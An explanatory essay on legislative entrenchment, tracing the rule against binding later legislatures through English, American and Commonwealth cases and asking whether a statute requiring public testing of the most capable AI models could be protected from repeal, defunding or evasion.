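# Legislative Entrenchment and Whether AI Oversight Can Be Made Permanent by Law

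## The rule against binding later legislatures

Legislative entrenchment means making a law harder to change or repeal than an ordinary law. A statute, which is a law passed through a legislature's usual procedure, stays in force until the legislature repeals it, and the same procedure is enough to do so. Legislators sometimes want a law to outlast their majority, since they might lose the same vote five years later. In Britain and the United States, the accepted rule is that a legislature cannot use a statute to stop a later legislature from changing or repealing its laws. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) urge American lawyers to drop this rule, but they report that the U.S. Supreme Court treats it as a constitutional axiom and that other scholars take it as given.

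A legislature can repeal a statute expressly, by saying so, or by implication, by passing a new statute that contradicts the old one without mentioning it. Implied repeal follows the last-in-time rule: when two laws of equal rank conflict, the later one prevails. The English jurist William Blackstone gave an example in *Introduction to the Laws of England*, the opening part of his *Commentaries* of 1765. If one act requires jurors in a certain kind of trial to have twenty pounds a year, and a later act sets the figure at twenty marks (a mark was two thirds of a pound), nobody can apply both, so the later figure replaces the earlier one. The conflict has to be real. If one act lets prosecutors take an offence to the quarter sessions (a local court) and a later act lets them take it to the assizes (judges on circuit), both acts stand and prosecutors may choose.

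### A county seat in Ohio

The best-known American case on the rule is *Newton v. Commissioners*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in its 1879 term. In February 1846 the Ohio legislature created Mahoning County and put the county seat, the town where the courts sit, at Canfield. The seat would count as "permanently established" there only after the people of Canfield gave a $5,000 bond towards public buildings and donated a lot for them. They built a courthouse that cost over $10,000, and in June 1848 the county commissioners accepted it as full payment. In 1874 the legislature passed a second statute, moving the seat to Youngstown if a majority of the county's voters agreed and Youngstown's citizens put up buildings worth at least $100,000. Voters approved the move, even though ballots left blank on the question counted as votes against it.

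Newton and other Canfield residents asked the Ohio courts to block it and lost. They appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, represented by James A. Garfield, who was elected president in 1880. The U.S. Constitution forbids states to pass laws impairing the obligation of contracts, and Garfield argued that Ohio had made an offer that Canfield had accepted and paid for.

Justice Swayne, writing for the Court, accepted that a state can sometimes bind itself by contract as a private person would, but only in bargains over private rights and property. There can be "no irrepealable law" on matters of government, which include where courts sit, which public offices exist and how the state uses its police power (its general power to regulate for health, safety and welfare). Each legislature has the same power over these matters as the one before it. Swayne reasoned that a legislature has to be able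 to deal with circumstances as they arise. If the people of Canfield could keep a county seat by court order, the people of a state capital could keep the capital in the same way, however badly the public needed to move it.

Swayne then assumed for the sake of argument that the contract Garfield described existed, and found that Ohio had honoured it. The county seat was "permanently established" in the same sense that a person acquires a permanent residence by moving in with the intention of staying, even if they leave thirty years later. If the legislators had meant to keep it at Canfield for ever, he reasoned, they would have said so. Lawyers for the county had also shown that Ohio had used the phrase for more than thirty-five county seats and had since moved many of them.

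Canfield would probably have lost the county seat even if the statute had been more explicit about permanence. Swayne relied on an Indiana case in which the legislature had declared that a town would be the permanent seat of Dearborn County "for ever thereafter", again after private citizens had agreed to build the courthouse. The Indiana court still let a later legislature move the seat. The 1846 statute in *Newton* used the word "permanently" but had no entrenching clause, meaning a clause that restricts how legislators may repeal or amend the statute, such as by requiring a two-thirds vote. Swayne's remarks about irrepealable laws are broad enough to cover such a clause, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not have one before it. In 1874, Ohio legislators fixed the seat at Youngstown only "until otherwise provided by law".

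### From Bacon to Dicey

The idea is much older. In 1495, ten years after Henry VII won the English crown in battle, Parliament passed a statute protecting anyone who fought for the reigning king. If a rival later took the throne, those soldiers could not be punished for their loyalty, either in the ordinary courts or through an act of attainder, a statute that convicts a person of treason without a trial. Under the 1495 statute, any future act of attainder against them would be void.

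The lawyer and statesman Francis Bacon, in *History of King Henry VII* (1622), admired the spirit of this law but thought its last part had no force. He argued that a supreme power cannot bind itself, just as a man cannot write a will that makes all his later wills void. As a precedent, he cited an act obtained by Henry VIII, who was afraid of dying while his son was a child. Under that act, no statute passed during a king's minority would bind the king unless he confirmed it at full age. The first act of Edward VI's reign repealed it while Edward was still a minor. Bacon did allow that such laws have their uses, because "things that do not bind, may satisfy for the time."

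Bacon wrote as though the rule were a truth of logic. The Tudor historian G. R. Elton takes a more modest view of the 1495 statute, as a measure to reassure the defeated Yorkists and Henry's own followers, and notes that nobody invoked it on the occasions when it might have helped. He also infers from the attempt to bind later parliaments that the doctrine of Parliament's unlimited power was still far from complete in 1495. On that reading, English lawyers developed the rule over time, along with the doctrine.

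By 1765 the rule was settled enough for Blackstone to list it among his rules for reading statutes: acts that cut down the power of later parliaments "bind not". He kept the 1495 statute for ordinary prosecutions and discarded only the part aimed at Parliament. He reasoned that Parliament is sovereign and has no superior, but an earlier parliament that could bind a later one would be its superior. Swayne's opinion in *Newton* also relies on the equality of legislatures. Equality alone does not determine which of two conflicting acts should prevail. The last-in-time rule favors the later act, but a person who doubts the rule against entrenchment will want a separate argument for that preference.

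The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, made the rule part of parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that Parliament may make or unmake any law and no court may set its Acts aside. He thought Parliaments had tried more than once to bind their successors and had always failed. The Act of Union with Scotland required professors at Scottish universities to subscribe to the Church's Confession of Faith "in all time coming", but Parliament abolished most of that requirement in 1853. The Act of Union with Ireland united the English and Irish churches "for ever", but the Irish Church Act of 1869 ended that union.

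### Laws that last without legal protection

Dicey's other example, which went the opposite way, was the Taxation of Colonies Act of 1778. Parliament passed it during the American war and renounced taxing its North American and West Indian colonies except to regulate trade. Dicey saw no legal difficulty in repealing the Act and thought a tax on New Zealand would be valid law, but he predicted that no parliament would ever impose one.

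Formal entrenchment comes from a legal rule, such as a required two-thirds vote, while practical entrenchment comes from the political, financial or organisational difficulty of repealing a law that has no such protection. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, call the latter functional entrenchment and give the American pension programme Social Security as their example. An ordinary majority could abolish it, but the programme created a large body of people ready to defend it, as President Franklin Roosevelt had planned.

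A party can also entrench itself in office by drawing electoral districts in its own favour or by keeping its opponents' supporters from voting. This may protect its statutes as well, since a party that cannot lose can keep its laws from being repealed, and Levinson and Sachs treat it as closely related to the other methods. Posner and Vermeule leave it out of their definition, with good reason. An entrenched statute limits what the winners of the next election can do, whereas rigging the election determines who wins and so affects every policy. A person might defend a two-thirds rule for one statute but find gerrymandering indefensible.

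Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that has just won power in Washington, wants strict climate regulation, and expects to lose power soon. It could try to amend the Constitution, pass a statute with a clause forbidding its repeal, or change the election rules in its favor. It could also work indirectly, for example by creating tradeable emissions permits, whose owners would then have a stake in keeping the scheme, or by giving broad powers to a sympathetic agency. Supporters of AI regulation have much the same options.

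### Undoing an AI law

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among much else, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the federal government. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, based on powers the president already has, and the next president can withdraw it without a vote in Congress. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. By May 2026 his administration had its own oversight plan, which Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) judged to be a worse version of Biden's.

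The 2023 order was the weakest kind of rule, so its fate is little evidence of how long a statute would survive. Elections also affect AI policy in other ways. After Democrats did well in the November 2026 midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, told companies to expect more oversight and enforcement activity from Congress in the coming year. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal AI standard was possible. State laws are vulnerable to federal action too. A presidential order of December 2025 targeted them, and The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) said California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state. The order could not repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one by passing a conflicting federal law,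 which American lawyers call preemption.

An oversight law will be harder to keep in place as it ages, because the firms it regulates are becoming a larger part of the economy. Ten years after it passes, they will have more to spend on lobbying against it, and more investors and employees on their side, than on the day it passed. Social Security gained defenders as it aged because it paid them, but a testing requirement pays no one, and if it works, the accidents it prevents are hard to notice.

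This section uses an imagined statute, the example AI law, to show what lasting protection would involve. The law would require public testing of the most capable AI models, create a public body to do the testing, and fund that body. A later government that disliked the law could try to undo it in three ways.

1. Repeal. In the United States this takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto. In Britain a government with a firm majority in the House of Commons can normally get it through. The repeal need not be express. A later statute allowing companies to release any model without government testing would displace the duty by implication, though one that merely set up a second testing office would not.
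2. Control by the executive. The statute stays as it is and the government takes over the body: it appoints a head who does not want to test anything, or leaves the senior posts empty. If officials decide which models count as "most capable", they can also raise the bar until no model reaches it. Biden's order drew its reporting line at models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and anyone with the power to move a number like that can empty the law without asking the legislature.
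3. Loss of funding. Public bodies spend money under an appropriation, the legislature's permission to spend, which it usually gives one year at a time. Without one, the duty to test remains on the statute book and there are no staff to carry it out.

The loss of funding is easy to underrate. Opponents of the law need a majority to repeal it, but if the money comes year by year, its supporters need a majority every year to keep it funded, and in the United States either house of Congress can refuse. The legislators who pass the example AI law cannot avoid this by promising ten years of funding, because a later legislature may decline to vote the money. It may also cancel a standing appropriation written into the statute.

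## Whether a law can forbid its own repeal

Francis Bacon thought a supreme power could no more bind itself than a man could write a will he could never change. If his logic is right, no wording could entrench the example AI law. Posner and Vermeule test this argument using a city park.

Their statute has two parts. Rule P bans bicycles from the park, and Clause R requires a two-thirds vote to repeal or amend P. In a chamber of 100 members, repealing P would take 67 votes, so 51 members who later wanted to allow bicycles again could not repeal it directly. But R protects only P and is itself ordinary statute, so the same 51 members could repeal R and then P. They might need to pass only one bill, because a new statute opening the park to bicycles would contradict both P and R and, by the usual rule of implied repeal, displace both.

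Suppose the drafters anticipate this and add another clause, R′, which requires 67 votes to repeal R. The 51 members can still repeal R′, then R, then P, in three votes. A fourth clause would only add a fourth vote. A clause that covers itself ends the regress. Under R\*, any repeal or amendment of P or of R\* takes two thirds, so 51 members are too few to repeal either, and any 34 members can keep the ban in place. Lawyers call R single entrenchment and R\* double entrenchment, or self-entrenchment.

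This logic does not require 67 votes to pass R\*, so a bare majority of 51 could enact a ban, or a duty to test AI models, that 66 of their successors could not repeal.

### Whether a clause can govern itself

Legislators have written clauses like R\*. Section 4 of the Knesset's *Basic Law* (1958), which sets out how Israelis elect their parliament, allows changes to "this section" only by a majority of all the members, which means 61 of the 120, regardless of how many attend. In *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, Eule (1987) noted that the Knesset had also written section 46 to protect section 4. He asked whether section 46 could protect itself, and wrote that if not, "the game seems endless."

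The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that no legal clause could refer to itself. Take the sentence "this very statement is false". To interpret it, a reader has to replace "this very statement" with the statement, which contains the same phrase, and so on without end. Ross concluded that such sentences have no meaning, and he extended the point to laws that are only partly about themselves. Clark summarises his view in *Self-Amendment Paradox* as the claim that a clause is meaningless in so far as it is self-referential. R\* would then reduce to R, and 51 votes would be enough.

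The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied with a clause of his own: "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section". The rest of the section gives the words "including this section" something definite to refer to. Suber, in *Self-Application*, part of a book on the puzzle, thinks Hart was clearly right, and reports that Ross, answering his critics, narrowed his ban to sentences that refer only to themselves. R\* covers the bicycle ban as well as itself, so it passes even Ross's revised test.

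Ross had a second argument, about contradiction, and it is harder to shake off. He had constitutions in mind, but it carries over to the park. Suppose that 67 members use R\* to lower its threshold from 67 votes to 60. Ross would set out their act as a deduction:

1. A change to R\* becomes law if 67 members vote for it, and only then.
2. 67 members voted for the 60-vote version.
3. So the 60-vote version is law, and 60 votes are enough to change it.

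The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. If legal change has to follow valid deductions, nobody can use R\* to alter R\*, even with all the required votes. Under the argument about meaning, 51 members could still repeal the bicycle ban, but under this one even all 100 would be unable to change its two-thirds clause.

As Suber points out, a higher rule could still protect a law from repeal. A statute has the constitution above it, so Ross's argument is a much weaker objection to an entrenched bicycle ban than to a constitution's amendment clause, which has no rule above it. Ross dealt with the constitutional case by supposing an unwritten higher rule that authorises changes to the clause. Suber objects in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* (1990) that this unwritten rule could itself never change,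 since nothing stands above it and it cannot amend itself.

The natural reply to Ross is that the 67-vote rule held until the vote and the 60-vote rule held afterwards, so they never conflicted. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) develops this reply. It traces the paradox to the lack of a time dimension in basic logic, and treats self-reference in legal change as a way of restoring it. Ross's defenders answer that the new rule gets its authority from the old one, and a premise cannot lapse halfway through a deduction. But legal change seems to differ from deduction in this respect. A couple who marry under one statute stay married after the legislature replaces it, because the old statute only had to be in force on the day of the wedding.

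Suber believes that no repair of this kind removes the contradiction, and that lawyers can accept it. Forty-seven of the fifty American states have used the amendment clause of their constitution to change that same clause, and no court has ever struck down such a change. On Suber's view, a rule is law because officials and the public accept it as law, even if it involves a logical contradiction. This view allows self-amendment but makes it harder to entrench a statute. If acceptance is what makes law, a later generation that does not accept R\* can repeal it by whatever vote it thinks sufficient, and Suber finds that courts typically allow this.

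### The rule behind the rules

Posner and Vermeule report a suggestion from the legal scholar David Strauss that reaches much the same conclusion. Every legal system rests on a basic rule, which Hart called the rule of recognition, that its officials use to decide what counts as law. If that rule gives effect to entrenching clauses, R is enough. Members who repeal R in the morning so that they can repeal P in the afternoon have cheated, even though R has no clause about its own repeal. If the basic rule gives no effect to entrenching clauses, R\* fails too. The later statute prevails under the last-in-time rule, and R\*, being only a statute, cannot override that rule.

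Posner and Vermeule decline to choose between self-reference and Strauss's account, since either would block the two-step repeal and they only need to show that entrenchment is possible. The choice matters a good deal to a drafter. If Strauss is right, adding "including this clause" makes a statute no stronger than the legal system already allows, and the drafter should ask what the country's judges and legislators accept.

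Officials have reached different conclusions about entrenching clauses that are not themselves protected from repeal. Britain's Parliament Act 1911 lets the House of Commons pass most bills without the House of Lords, but excludes a bill to lengthen Parliament's own term. In the *Jackson* case of 2005, judges considered whether the Commons could use the 1911 procedure to delete the exclusion and then use it again to lengthen the term. Lord Nicholls thought not, because the exclusion implied a bar on "achieving the same result by two steps rather than one". *Does Content Count?* (Oakley 2024), a study of entrenchment in New Zealand, cites the remark as a sign that single entrenchment may now be as strong as double. The remark is useful but limited evidence, because the 1911 Act offers a shortcut and leaves the ordinary route through both houses open.

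New Mexico's constitution has a section on amendments that, under a separate section, only a convention may change. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* recounts that in 1970 the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the protecting section. On that view, a second ordinary amendment could then change the section it had protected.

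Logic does not rule out a law that forbids its own repeal. Hart wrote that "no necessity of logic, still less of nature" prevents one parliament from binding the next, and Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, takes this remark as the right starting point. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A legislature with continuing power can pass any law at any time except one that reduces its future power, while a legislature with self-embracing power can pass that law too. Both kinds are coherent, and Bacon simply assumed that Parliament had the continuing kind. His comparison with wills undermines that assumption, because a man cannot make an unalterable will only because the law of wills does not allow it, and he can still bind himself for decades by signing a contract. Whether the U.S. Constitution permits entrenched statutes is a separate question.

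### Getting round a law without repealing it

Even if R\* works and everybody respects it, the 51 members can still get around it, and Posner and Vermeule list several ways. The legislature could define a bicycle as a two-wheeler made before 1900 and call anything newer a "shmicycle". It could fine police officers $1,000 for ticketing a cyclist, or order the park police to concentrate on litter. It could cut the property tax of anyone who pays a bicycle fine. Or it could close the Jane Doe Park and reopen it as the John Smith Recreational Area, which is not a "park".

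Each of these has a counterpart for the example AI law. A later legislature could define the "most capable" models as those trained before 2026 and call all later ones "advanced systems". It could forbid the testing body's staff from bringing a case against any developer, or give a tax credit to firms that pay a penalty for skipping the tests. It could also close the testing body and transfer its duty to a statistics office that employs no engineers. Each change would take 51 votes and leave the original statute on the books with its wording unchanged.

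Posner and Vermeule are untroubled by such evasions, because judges have to spot disguised conflicts all the time. Tax lawyers invent transactions that comply with the letter of the code, and states pass laws that quietly obstruct federal ones. If entrenchment were impossible because it can be evaded, constitutions would be impossible too. That answers the conceptual objection, but some evasions are harder for a judge to condemn than others. The shmicycle is an obvious sham. Telling the police to concentrate on litter, however, is the kind of decision legislatures make every year, and it contradicts nothing in a bicycle ban that doesn't mention policing.

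The drafters could widen R\* until it covered enforcement, staffing and the definition of a covered model. The definition is hard to protect because any computing threshold, like the one in President Biden's 2023 order, needs revision as training methods change. If R\* protects the threshold, 34 members can block an update that nearly everyone thinks necessary. Without that protection, 51 members can raise the threshold until the law covers no models. Letting the testing body set the threshold avoids both problems but leaves the choice to whoever controls the body.

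The same can be done to a constitution's own protections. The U.S. Constitution forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a disaster that left several states with a thousand people each, and suggested that the country might rename the Senate "The Council of Elders" and reapportion its seats. Something similar happened in New Mexico, probably by accident. In 1964 the state amended its article on the legislature, limiting legislative sessions in even-numbered years to a short list of business that left out constitutional amendments. The attorney general at the time advised that this had implicitly altered the protected section on amendments without a convention, but a later attorney general read the texts differently.

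An evasion can also be worse than a repeal. Eule repeats Fuller's example and adds one from the Book of Esther. King Ahasuerus ordered the killing of all the Jews in his kingdom and then regretted it, but a royal edict could not be revoked. So he issued a second edict allowing the Jews to arm themselves and strike first, and more than seventy-five thousand people died. Nobody need have died if the king could have cancelled his first order.

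### Binding without a court

The 51 members might instead ignore R\*, vote to repeal P and declare the repeal passed. Posner and Vermeule think this repeal would be illegal but take no position on whether a court should strike it down. They reject the view, which they associate with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, that law is whatever judges will enforce. In their view, a legislature can have a legal duty that only the legislature can apply.

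Since 1956, New Zealand's electoral statute has required either 75 percent of the House of Representatives or a majority in a referendum to change a few provisions, including the voting age. According to Oakley, the legislators of 1956 thought this requirement had only moral force, and they left the clause imposing it open to repeal by a simple majority so that no court would have to rule on it. The House later came to regard itself as legally bound, but still believed that the courts could not interfere in its proceedings. In 1975 the Speaker ruled that an amendment on electoral quotas had failed, although it had won a simple majority.

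American judges are also reluctant to review how a legislature votes. A 1977 federal statute made each house of Congress wait 60 days between considering similar proposals to waive rules for an Alaskan pipeline. Opponents sued, arguing that the House had not waited long enough in 1981, but a federal appeals court declined to enforce what it called "housekeeping" rules. Another federal judge dismissed a challenge to the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets a minority block a vote by refusing to end debate. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) quotes the judge's finding that there were no "judicially manageable standards" for reviewing the Senate's debate rules. Eule had argued the opposite in 1987, saying that a court would only have to decide whether one Senate's rules bind the next.

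Doran concludes that an entrenching clause might be constitutional and still have no effect on Congress, except so far as later members chose to honour it. The Constitution lets each house determine its own rules, so a later Congress that broke the clause would itself decide whether it had legislated validly.

A simple majority sometimes votes to keep a rule that limits simple majorities. In 1969 opponents of the filibuster argued that a new Senate could change its debate rules without the two-thirds vote that the old rules required. Vice President Humphrey, presiding, ruled in their favour, and the Senate overruled him by 53 votes to 45.

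Sterk (2003) argues in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment* that Posner and Vermeule's whole case is incoherent because it leaves the courts' role open. The New Zealand ruling and the Senate vote suggest otherwise, since legislators in both places treated a rule as binding without a judge forcing them to. But Sterk's objection has practical force, because the Speaker was applying a rule the House already accepted, and most senators in 1969 wanted to keep theirs. A government that won an election by promising to scrap AI testing would have little reason to obey a 67-vote requirement if nobody outside the chamber could enforce it.

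## Parliamentary sovereignty and limits a parliament sets on itself

Courts would be the obvious body to hold a later government to a two-thirds clause, but British courts start from Dicey's doctrine that Parliament, meaning the Commons, the Lords and the monarch acting together, may "make or unmake any law whatever". Saunders and Dziedzic, in *Parliamentary Sovereignty and Written Constitutions in Comparative Perspective*, add that all Acts therefore have equal status, so no Act ranks above the rest as constitutional law.

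Whether Parliament's power to make "any law whatever" covers a law requiring a two-thirds Commons vote to end AI testing depends on which of Hart's two kinds of unlimited power Parliament has. Continuing power cannot be used to bind later parliaments, but self-embracing power can. Hart thought the kind a parliament has depends on what judges and officials in its country accept, and that in Britain they accepted the continuing kind.

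### Wade's argument and Jennings's reply

The English lawyer William Wade tried to show that British judges could not accept anything else, short of a revolution. His article *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty* (1955) is still the standard case against entrenchment in Britain. It runs roughly as follows:

1. British courts obey Acts of Parliament, and when two Acts conflict they obey the later one.
2. No Act gave them this rule. An Act that tried to do so would carry weight only if the courts already obeyed Acts.
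3. Every Act gets its authority from the rule, so no Act has the authority to change it.
4. An Act that forbids its own repeal by a simple majority therefore leaves the rule as it was. When a simple majority repeals the Act, the courts will obey the repeal.

Wade called the rule that courts obey Acts of Parliament "the ultimate political fact" on which the whole system of legislation depends. He traced it to the revolution of 1688 and thought only another revolution could change it. By revolution he meant a change in what judges obey, which could happen without violence.

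Step 3 is open to doubt, since American states have used the amendment clauses of their constitutions to change those same clauses. A defender of Wade can answer that the clauses depend on a settled habit of obeying the state constitution, which no amendment touches. That seems right, but it leaves open what exactly British judges are in the habit of obeying. It could be whatever the Commons, Lords and monarch pass by simple majority, or whatever they pass by the procedure the law lays down at the time. For most of British history the same documents have fit both descriptions, so the habit alone does not show which is correct.

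The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings had chosen the second description. In *The Law and the Constitution*, he treated legal sovereignty as a name for the power to make laws of any kind "in the manner required by law". Parliament can change any law, so it can change the law that sets the manner. Under this manner-and-form theory, a parliament can bind its successors on the procedure for making law but not on its content. It could not prevent later parliaments from ever ending AI testing, but it could require the votes of two thirds of the Commons before a bill to do so goes to the monarch. R. F. V. Heuston later restated the theory as the "new view" of sovereignty. He saw it partly as a protection against abuse of power, since Parliament could make it harder for itself to pass some kinds of law.

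The theory depends on a sharper distinction between procedure and content than exists. A clause that required a unanimous vote of MPs for repeal would concern only procedure, yet it would prevent repeal as surely as a ban.

Michael Gordon has revived the manner and form theory on democratic grounds in *Parliamentary Sovereignty in the UK Constitution* (2015). According to Lakin (2018), in *The manner and form theory of parliamentary sovereignty*, Gordon argues that because political communities disagree about rights and justice, they should settle such questions by majority vote, and the law should not limit either the content of legislation or the procedures a majority may adopt. Gordon rejects Heuston's reason for the theory, partly because a supermajority rule gives some votes more weight than others. He therefore defends Parliament's power to pass a two-thirds clause, although his argument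 for majority voting is also a reason not to pass one. Lakin objects that Gordon puts changes of legislative procedure at the centre of the constitution even though they are rare.

Jennings thought judges would have a legal duty to enforce the clause, while Wade thought that by enforcing it they would be starting a new constitutional order. This disagreement makes little difference to someone drafting a law, because on either view the clause would work if judges enforced it and fail if they didn't.

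### The price of slums

The English cases usually cited against entrenchment are about compensation for slum property. An Act of 1919 set the terms of compensation for land that public authorities took compulsorily. Section 7 provided that other Acts, so far as inconsistent with it, "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The Housing Act 1925 then offered owners of unfit houses less money. In *Vauxhall Estates v Liverpool Corporation* (1932) and *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), owners argued that "shall not have effect" also applied to Acts passed after the 1919 Act.

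The judges applied the 1925 terms in both cases. In *Ellen Street*, Lord Justice Maugham added that Parliament cannot bind itself "as to the form of subsequent legislation". If he was right, Parliament cannot require a later Act to use clear words, let alone to pass by a two-thirds vote.

These cases concern Westminster, so they cannot be dismissed as colonial. But Loveland (2022), in *The Right Honourable Boris Johnson MP v The Prime Minister*, argues that Maugham answered a question that was not properly before him. The heading of section 7 refers to "existing enactments", and Loveland finds nothing in its text to suggest that legislators in 1919 wanted to control later Acts. On this reading, the owners' lawyers invented the section's entrenching effect, and the judges could have rejected their argument without making such broad remarks. Even on the owners' reading, section 7 contained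 no majority requirement, so the cases are a poor test of a clause that has one.

### Legislatures created by statute

Manner-and-form theorists get their best examples from the former British Empire. In 1929 the conservative government of New South Wales expected Labour to win the next state election and abolish the upper house, the Legislative Council. Shortly before the 1930 election, the government's majority added section 7A to the state constitution. It required voters to approve any bill to abolish the Council, or to repeal section 7A itself, in a referendum before the bill could go for royal assent. Labour won, passed repeal bills through both houses, and made clear it would hold no referendum.

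Sir Arthur Trethowan, a member of the Council, sued to stop its President from sending the bills for assent. He won in Australia's High Court in 1931 and again in 1932 before the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from the empire. By then Labour was out of office, and the new government had no interest in the bills.

*Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* is as close as any case comes to the example AI law. An outgoing government used a simple majority to impose a harder procedure on its successors, and judges enforced it because of a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. The Act let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions only in the "manner and form" required by the law in force. Wade thought the case "may be disposed of in a moment" because Westminster, unlike New South Wales, has no legal superior.

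The Australian judge Owen Dixon wrote that if a British Act forbade anyone to present a certain bill for royal assent before a referendum, presenting it would be unlawful and the courts would have to say so. If the bill received assent anyway, he wrote, the courts "might be called upon to consider" whether Parliament had really acted. He left open what should happen to the resulting Act.

The South Africa Act 1909, the British statute that united four colonies, required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together to take away non-white voters' rights in the Cape on grounds of race. Section 152 required the same majority to change that rule. The Statute of Westminster 1931 then allowed the South African parliament to repeal British laws. In 1951 the National Party government used the ordinary procedure to move Cape Coloured voters to a separate roll. It argued that its parliament was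 now as sovereign as Britain's and that the two-thirds rule had lapsed.

In *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) the country's highest court unanimously struck the statute down. Chief Justice Centlivres reasoned that South Africa was a fully sovereign state whose parliament sat as two houses for most laws and as one for a few. Saunders and Dziedzic call this way of reconciling sovereignty with special procedures a "convenient exercise in sophistry". *Harris* still takes the argument further than *Trethowan*, because by 1952 no higher authority outside the country was left to enforce the rule. But the South African parliament had been subject to the rule since its creation, whereas a British parliament that passed a two-thirds clause would be restricting a power it already had.

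The government then passed a statute turning members of parliament into a "High Court of Parliament" that could overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down too. It next changed the composition of the Senate until it had the two-thirds majority it needed, and in 1956 it got its voting law, which the courts upheld. A British two-thirds rule that covered the House of Lords would have the same weakness, because no law limits how many peers a prime minister can have the monarch create.

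Jennings had helped to draft the 1946 constitution of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. It allowed amendments only if the Speaker certified that two thirds of all the members of the lower house had voted for them. A 1958 Act provided for bribery tribunals whose members the Judicial Service Commission had not appointed, although the constitution required it to, and the bill carried no certificate. One of these tribunals convicted a man named Ranasinghe. In *The Bribery Commissioner v. Ranasinghe* (1964), the Privy Council held that the conviction was void because the tribunal had no lawful members, even though the 1958 Act had received royal assent.

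Lord Pearce wrote that a legislature cannot "ignore the conditions of law-making" in the instrument that regulates its power, whether or not the legislature is sovereign. This supports Jennings's view, because it means a parliament can be sovereign without being able to do everything by simple majority. That support is limited because Westminster has no founding instrument of this kind. An entrenched British AI Act would have to be both an ordinary statute and one of the conditions of law-making, and the case does not settle whether that is possible. Ceylon's two-thirds rule lasted only until 1972, when a constituent assembly replaced the whole constitution without using its amendment procedure.

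### The hunting ban

In *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), a committee of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether Westminster had validly passed the Hunting Act 2004. The Commons had used the Parliament Act 1911 to pass the Act, which banned hunting with dogs, without the Lords' consent. A 1949 Act had shortened the delay the Lords could impose and, according to a UK Parliament briefing, had itself been passed by the 1911 procedure. The claimants, who all had an interest in fox-hunting, argued that the 1911 Act had delegated power to the Commons and the monarch, and that a delegate cannot enlarge its own powers. The judges rejected the argument and treated the 1949 Act and the hunting ban as full Acts of Parliament.

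Some of the judges also speculated about whether Parliament can bind itself. Lady Hale suggested that if Parliament can redefine itself "downwards", by dropping the need for the Lords' consent, it may also be able to redefine itself "upwards", by requiring a particular majority or a referendum, but she left that question "for another day". Lord Steyn went further, saying that if Parliament required a two-thirds majority in both houses for some specific purpose, that requirement "could not be disregarded". Lord Hope thought that parliamentary sovereignty was no longer absolute, but also wrote that even the most skilful draftsman cannot entrench an Act.

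None of these remarks binds a later court. The 1911 Act is also an odd precedent for a two-thirds rule because, as Young points out in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, it made legislation easier to pass. Loveland replies that the Act also redefined Parliament in a way that made legislating harder, by imposing waiting periods on bills passed without the Lords' consent. But a government can instead ask the Lords to agree, so the waiting periods restrict only an optional route.

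Ekins argues in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* that the King, Lords and Commons used the 1911 Act to agree in advance how to act together when they disagree about a bill, and did not redefine Parliament. The Act's bar on lengthening Parliament's term therefore limits only the procedure for passing bills without the Lords' consent. If he is right, *Jackson* does not support a clause requiring a two-thirds majority.

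### An imaginary judgment

Loveland's article is a fictional version of the judgment the UK Supreme Court would have to write to uphold entrenchment. In it, a Conservative government trailing in the polls passes an Act to keep Britain out of the European Union. Repealing the Act requires 400 of the 650 MPs to vote in favour at the final stage in the Commons, then a referendum in which three quarters of registered voters take part and 55 percent of them vote yes. The repealing Act must also be titled *The United Kingdom Surrender of National Sovereignty Act*. Labour wins the election and introduces a one-line repeal, which gets 330 votes. The opposition leader sues, and the court halts the bill.

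The imaginary judges first address an old rule that a court may look only at the official roll of Acts and may not ask how a bill got through Parliament. They trace it to Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689, which keeps courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament. Article 9 is itself statute, so Parliament can disapply it, and the imaginary Act does so expressly. The judges then reason from *Factortame*, a case about European law, that Parliament has already limited how its successors may legislate, and from *Jackson* that it can redefine itself. If Parliament can create modest limits, they see no ground for a court to refuse larger ones.

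The new prime minister, appearing in person, objects that an Act passed by a majority of 50 should not be able to require a majority of 150 for its repeal. The judges answer that no court could apply such a test, because it would have to decide, for instance, whether a referendum is a stricter requirement than a 55 percent vote in the Commons.

Most of the story's reasoning holds together, though a story cannot show what real judges would do. Its weakest step is from modest limits to larger ones. A rule requiring clear words for repeal would still let 326 MPs repeal the Act openly, but a 400-vote rule would stop them. A judge could consistently enforce the first rule and refuse to enforce the second.

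Loveland calls the piece "designedly full of holes", and some of them would matter to anyone copying the design. The court does not promise to strike down a repeal that has already received royal assent, and it declines to say whether the government could amend the Act until its protections meant nothing and then repeal it.

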